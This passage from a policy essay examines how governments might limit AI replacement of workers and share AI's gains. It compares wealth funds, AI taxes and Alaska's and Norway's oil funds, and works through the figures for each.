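The insurer could also close its claims department and pay a contractor that uses AI. This would formally be outsourcing, so a rule about the insurer's own use of AI might not apply. The dockworkers' contract deals with this problem for chassis, the trailers that carry containers. An employer that operates a pool of chassis may sell them only to a buyer that agrees to keep using the union's members for repairs until September 2030, and to impose the same condition on the next buyer.

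American labour law restricts agreements about whom an employer may do business with, but it allows unions to protect work their members have traditionally done. The Supreme Court applied this exception to the dockworkers' container rules in 1985. A statute could go further and make the insurer responsible for how its contractors staff the work it outsources.

New firms are a more serious problem. A rival insurer could start with 40 engineers and a set of AI agents, and never employ a clerk. It would then have no clerks to dismiss and no clerical vacancies to fill. Unless it was publicly traded, it would also be too small to report under the New York bill.

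If the newer insurer's lower costs let it take customers from the older one, the older insurer would have an ordinary business reason to dismiss its clerks, the kind the Hangzhou court found missing in Zhou's case. A limit that applies only to existing workforces can therefore lead to the loss of the jobs it was meant to protect. A human-role rule or a charge on each claim would apply to both companies equally.

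A foreign supplier could process an insurer's claims abroad and send back only the decisions. The state cannot inspect the supplier's payroll, but it can still regulate the insurer. The Illinois law similarly covers therapy offered to the public in the state, including over the internet. Illinois can enforce the law more effectively against a company with an office or bank account there than against an anonymous app.

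Rules on an employer's own conduct still apply when it uses open-weight models, but evidence is harder to find. An insurer that buys access from OpenAI leaves invoices and usage records. If it runs a downloaded model on its own computers, it could easily hide the software, though a large employer would struggle to hide cutting 319 clerks' jobs. Inspectors may then have to rely on payrolls, chip purchases and reports from employees.

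### Why employers misreport the cause

Whether employers attribute layoffs to AI depends partly on whom they are telling. In almost a year, they reported no layoffs caused by AI to the New York labour department. Yet SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds affecting more than 185,000 workers by July 2026, and AI or automation was cited as a cause in 56% of these rounds. The figures cover different companies and periods, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

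Companies have a reason to blame AI for job cuts, because "AI has made us more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "our sales are disappointing". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and attributed the cut to AI in a letter to shareholders. AI may well explain part of the cut.

Employers gain nothing by mentioning AI to a labour department, and they may worry that officials will use the answer against them. Workers are not a reliable check either. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, but noted that AI can make a broader restructuring possible without anyone calling the resulting layoffs AI layoffs. Zhou's employer, for example, gave organisational restructuring as its reason.

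A penalty for AI layoffs would make employers even less likely to admit to them. Special benefits for workers displaced by AI would encourage overreporting, since employees would want AI listed as the cause and their employers would have little reason to object. Tying either a penalty or a benefit to the employer's stated reason is therefore risky. A charge on automated calls or a rule about vacancies avoids this problem because it relies on facts an auditor can check.

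### Measuring whether a limit works

The number of reported AI layoffs is a poor measure of success, because it falls whether employers keep people or relabel the layoffs. A government would learn more from hiring, especially of young people in exposed occupations, and from total employment in an industry, which has to include contractors and new firms. The limit is failing, even if everyone obeys it, when covered employers keep their clerks but steadily lose business to companies that never employed any.

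Officials also need to estimate what would have happened without the limit. If the limit applied only to employers with more than 50 staff, they could compare firms just above that size with firms just below it. A sudden increase in firms with 49 or 50 employees would show that some were staying small to avoid the rule, and would make the comparison less reliable. Officials could also compare results with those in a neighbouring state that has no limit.

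Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers and sales of $10 billion a year. After three years under a limit, covered firms employ 6,000 more people than the comparison predicts, but contractors and new firms have taken over work that would have employed 2,000. The limit has preserved 4,000 jobs. If it has also raised prices by 2%, customers pay an extra $200 million a year for the same purchases:

$200 million / 4,000 jobs = $50,000 per job

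If losing one of these jobs would cost a worker $20,000 a year, compensating the workers in cash would be much cheaper than the limit. If the limit raised prices by only 0.5%, each job preserved would cost $12,500, and the limit would look much better. The calculation leaves out people who stop buying because of the higher price, so officials should also measure sales.

Public services may have no price to measure, so any harm from restricting AI would appear as longer waits. The Manhattan Institute cites a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants used an AI assistant and reported saving 26 minutes a day. That is 5.4% of an eight-hour day, equivalent to about 54 extra staff in an office of 1,000, if the civil servants estimated correctly and used the time well. New York could compare its agencies' processing times for applications with those of similar agencies in states that let AI take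 over such work.

At one terminal in Long Beach, California, autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced human operators. The East Coast dockworkers' contract forbids this. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. Researchers could estimate how much of this lag is due to automation by comparing the two coasts' fees, accident rates and containers moved per hour, adjusting for ship size and terminal layout.

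All these measurements take time. At 12% turnover, a complete hiring freeze removes only 120 of the insurer's 1,000 clerks in the first year, so a single year of data could easily miss the effect of a limit. New York's ban for public employers expires in July 2028, so legislators who want evidence before deciding whether to renew it would need to start collecting data now.

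## Sharing the proceeds where replacement is permitted

If a government lets employers replace workers with AI, the gains do not automatically reach the people who lose their jobs. In the earlier customer service example, 400,000 representatives together lost $8 billion a year, while their employers saved $16 billion and the AI company made $3 billion. The gains would more than cover the losses, but someone has to collect the money and pay it out. A government could do this through a public wealth fund or a tax, or it could give people free use of the AI.

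### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Senator Sanders's fund would start with an estimated $7 trillion in AI company shares, and the U.S. Senate text would let Congress spend 5% of its average value, or $350 billion, each year. Shared equally among 340 million people, this gives

$350 billion / 340 million = about $1,030 each

With a dividend of $1,030 per person, a family of four would receive about $4,100. But a clerk who loses a $50,000 job would get back only 2% of her pay, or about 5% of her loss if she finds another job at $30,000. The $1,030 is a maximum, because the bill deducts running costs and lets Congress spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of paying it out.

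To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would need

340 million × $12,000 / 5% = $81.6 trillion

This is almost 12 times the estimate. Since the public would own only half of each company, the companies together would have to be worth about $163 trillion, more than all the world's listed companies were worth at the end of 2025.

If AI share prices fell by 50%, the dividend would fall to $515. The bill averages the fund's value over a single fiscal year, so the full cut would reach households within two years. Averaging over five years would reduce the first payment after a crash by only 10%, to about $926, and give families time to adjust.

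The harm done by a crash would also depend on its cause. If AI shares fell because AI had disappointed employers, fewer people would have lost their jobs, so the smaller dividend would do less harm. But if they fell because free open-weight models had become as good as paid ones, employers would go on replacing workers while the dividend shrank.

### Whether the companies could pay it

If the fund kept its shares, most of the $350 billion would have to come from dividends, and the companies probably could not pay that much. If investors pay $30 for each dollar of yearly profit, companies worth $14 trillion earn about $467 billion. Even if the companies paid out all of it, the public's half would be $233 billion, or $686 a person.

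Anthropic is further from being able to pay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its free cash flow (cash left after investment) at about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026. If the second half matched the first and Anthropic paid out all the cash, a fund that owned half of the company would receive $3.45 billion for the year. At $2 trillion, the top of the expected valuation range, 5% of the fund's stake would be $50 billion. This gap could narrow quickly, since Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, but the company cannot cancel about 70% of its large computing contracts by value.

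The fund could raise the rest by selling shares, but it would gradually lose its votes. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 18% after 20 years:

50% × 0.95²⁰ = 17.9%

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would own shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the plan at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

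Owning shares in employers as well as AI companies is an advantage over Sanders's design. In the customer service example, employers gained more than five times as much as the AI company, and a fund that held only AI shares would miss their gain. A broader fund would also lose less if cheap models destroyed the AI companies' profits. It would still miss any gains that competition passed on to customers as lower prices.

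The proposal is much vaguer about who would pay. OpenAI admits that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", according to The Decoder, but leaves the funding method to later talks between policymakers and companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman has separately suggested that each leading company give 5% of its equity. If this covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the fund would be worth about $700 billion, and a 5% payout would give each American $103 a year.

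Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it would expand the government's investment accounts for children to cover young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At around 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and pay for the basic needs of people who had exhausted them. It would consider a basic income, a wealth fund or new taxes on AI only if unemployment exceeded historical peaks, and it does not yet advocate any of these.

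The investment accounts would help the next generation more than today's clerks, as Anthropic acknowledges. A deposit of $1,000 that grows by 5% a year is worth only about $1,630 after ten years. Wage insurance would help sooner. If it covered half the difference in pay, the clerk who moved from $50,000 to $30,000 would receive $10,000 a year. Anthropic notes that American evidence on wage insurance is encouraging but that Canadian and German evidence is less so.

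Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone somewhat further. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he urged governments to prepare for a basic income, funded by AI companies or by a higher capital gains tax, in case AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. So far it has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, about a dollar per American.

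### Taxing AI profits or use

A tax can start without any transfer of shares, and the government can spend the money on the people who need it most. The same $350 billion that gives everyone $1,030 could instead pay 17.5 million displaced workers $20,000 each. To avoid arguments about whether AI caused a particular job loss, the government could pay anyone whose earnings had fallen sharply, whatever the cause.

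Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would spend its money in this more selective way. Despite its name, it is a government spending programme, not a wealth fund. The Office of Senator Kelly's *AI for America* proposes that leading AI companies pay into it, perhaps according to their use of power and water, their advertising profits or their windfall revenues. The money would go to training, apprenticeships, energy infrastructure and more generous unemployment insurance. Congress would not have to approve the spending each year, so workers could rely on the fund more than on Sanders's dividend. But Kelly sets no contribution rates, so the number of people the fund could help is unknown.

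Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy that data centres use, with larger sites paying more. She also calls for a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains (Warren, 2026, *Warren for TIME*). She would spend the money on universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. Health care is a sensible priority, since many Americans lose their insurance when they lose their job.

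The energy tax could pay for only a small part of this, so Warren's broader taxes would have to provide nearly all the money. Data centres use about 4% of American electricity, or roughly 160 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $1.6 billion, or about $5 a person. Raising $350 billion would take a tax of about $2.19 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 25 times what American factories pay for electricity.

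| Source of the money | Yearly total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| **5% of a $7 trillion fund** | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| **The same fund after a 50% fall in prices** | $175 billion | $515 |
| **Half of the companies' profits, by ownership or tax** | $233 billion | $686 |
| **5% of a fund holding Altman's 5% stakes** | $35 billion | $103 |
| **One cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres** | $1.6 billion | $5 |

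Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax on AI use cannot both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because discouraging use leaves less to tax. A tax on each token would also fall on a clinic that uses AI to see more patients. A tax on windfall profits would avoid both problems, but there may be no windfall for years. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

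Gordon and Patel would instead tax all income from capital more effectively. This seems the better way to raise money, because it would also collect from employers that save on wages. A fund works better when AI companies' shares rise long before their profits do, though the public can spend that gain only by selling shares or waiting for dividends.

### Free AI services

OpenAI also wants everyone to have access to useful and affordable AI, though not necessarily to the most powerful models. Buying every American a subscription at $20 a month would cost the government about $82 billion a year. This is less than a quarter of the cost of Sanders's dividend, and the government could probably negotiate a discount.

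For someone who needs help with a legal dispute or a medical bill, the service could easily be worth more than $240, but she cannot pay her rent with it. Developers already offer free versions of their assistants, so the added benefit would be smaller than the price suggests. Free access would also give a displaced clerk little advantage in finding work, since every other applicant would have the same tool.

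Altman has suggested giving people a share of computing power that they could use, sell or donate. Selling it would turn a free service into income, but that income would fall as computing became cheaper. Free services are therefore a reasonable addition to cash but a poor replacement for it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The fund now holds more than $89 billion. A payout of 5% would be about $4.5 billion, or $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people, but the dividend in 2025 was only $1,000. Legislators spend most of the money on public services, which Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax to fund.

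The payment has also been unpredictable. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to a dividend unless legislators approved the money. Sanders's bill would have the same weakness, because Congress would decide each year how much to pay.

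Alaskans strongly defend the dividend. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings for government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a much larger dividend. The next year he vetoed about $130 million of the state university's funding, although he later agreed to a smaller cut spread over several years. A large dividend can therefore leave less money for education.

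The dividend does not seem to have stopped people working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, but others spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff.

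This is good evidence about payments of one or two thousand dollars, but much weaker evidence about payments of $12,000, which more people could live on. The extra spending would also create fewer jobs if businesses could meet the new demand with AI.

### Norway's rules

Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026). That is about $357,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people, compared with about $20,600 for each American in Sanders's fund. Norwegians receive no dividend. The money supports the ordinary budget, including schools, hospitals and pensions.

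Norway's government puts its oil revenue into the fund and may take out, on average over time, only the expected return after inflation, which it currently estimates at 3%. It can take more in a recession and less in a boom, so public spending doesn't have to follow share prices. The central bank manages the investments, which are all outside the country.

By this standard, Sanders's 5% is high. If the American fund earned 3% after inflation and paid out 5%, its real value would fall by about 2% a year, or 40% over 25 years. AI shares might earn much more than 3%, but a prudent government would not promise that money before earning it. A 3% payout from $7 trillion would give each American $618.

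### Would the state stop investing in its people?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could make governments and companies behave like the rulers of badly run oil states. Most governments depend on their people's work for tax revenue, so they have a selfish reason to provide schools and hospitals. A ruler who lives on oil has less reason to. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position, and workers could no longer pressure their governments by striking. A dividend would not solve the problem, because a state that did not need its citizens could stop paying it.

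Some research on oil states supports this. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because their governments could keep taxes low and buy support. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), by Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, found that Brazilian towns with oil revenue reported spending much more on public services, but residents saw little improvement.

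Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the general pattern. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and could keep more of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, putting AI profits in state hands could create the danger that Drago and Laine describe.

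The evidence on education is also mixed. Countries where resources make up a large share of the economy tend to invest less in schooling, but resources can make up a large share of a poor country's economy simply because it has little other industry. Jean-Philippe Stijns (2006) found that countries with more mineral wealth per person tended to have more schooling. The Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on schools and hospitals without giving their citizens much power, so oil money does not always lead a government to neglect its people, although it may make neglect easier.

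Norway and Botswana escaped the worst effects of resource wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when companies found oil in 1969. Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and its elected governments used diamond revenue to build roads and schools. Both had institutions that could restrain their leaders before most of the money arrived. The US has such institutions too, which is a reason for optimism and for writing the fund's rules while the fund is still small.

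Sanders's $350 billion would not make the US resemble an oil state. Federal revenue is about $5.2 trillion a year, and about three-quarters of it comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. The political economist Giacomo Luciani put the threshold for a state living on resource income at about 40% of revenue. A fund that paid everyone $12,000 would exceed it even if other revenue stayed the same:

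$4.08 trillion / ($5.2 trillion + $4.08 trillion) = 44%

A dividend large enough to live on would therefore also create the risk. The comparison with oil may even be too optimistic, because AI, unlike oil, could replace some police officers, soldiers and officials.

### Whether shareholders would vote for a limit

A public dividend gives voters a reason to oppose limits on replacement. If a proposed limit reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 20%, each person would lose about $206 a year, or $824 for a family of four. Many families might accept this to protect their neighbours' jobs. If the dividend were $12,000 per person, the same limit would cost a family of four $9,600 a year, and far fewer families would accept it.

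The Treasury's interests would change too. If each representative in the customer service example earned $20,000 less, and that income would have been taxed at 25%, the Treasury would lose $2 billion a year. This gives it a reason to protect the jobs. If the public fund owned half of the AI company, it would receive $1.5 billion, which would offset three-quarters of the loss. Even without that stake, the Treasury might gain overall if it could tax the employers' savings. Gordon and Patel describe new projections in which AI reduces federal debt most when workers lose their jobs to it and the savings go to the wealthy.

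Norway is a small example of this pressure. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed them. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The fund's owners did not want to lose those returns, even though they receive no dividend.

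Spreading the fund's investments would weaken the conflict. Norway's fund holds foreign shares, so a vote to restrict drilling at home would not reduce the return on what it already owns. An American fund could gradually sell its AI shares and invest in a broad range of companies around the world. A limit on replacement would then cost voters much less, but the public would give up the shareholder votes that Sanders wants it to have.

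Supporters of public ownership reply that sharing the gains makes replacement fair. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* bases the public's claim to those gains on the data used to train AI, as Sanders does. If everyone owned part of the AI, voters who chose to permit replacement would share the gains instead of handing them to a few founders. On this view, there is nothing wrong with a dividend that makes people more willing to accept useful technology.

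That is a good answer to the complaint that AI will enrich only its owners, but a weaker one to the clerk, because a lawyer who kept her job would receive the same $1,030. A fairer rule would pay displaced workers first and divide only what was left. In the customer service example, the fund's $1.5 billion would leave $6.5 billion of the representatives' loss uncovered. The government could raise the rest by taxing the employers' savings at about 41%, which would still leave the employers $9.5 billion better off.
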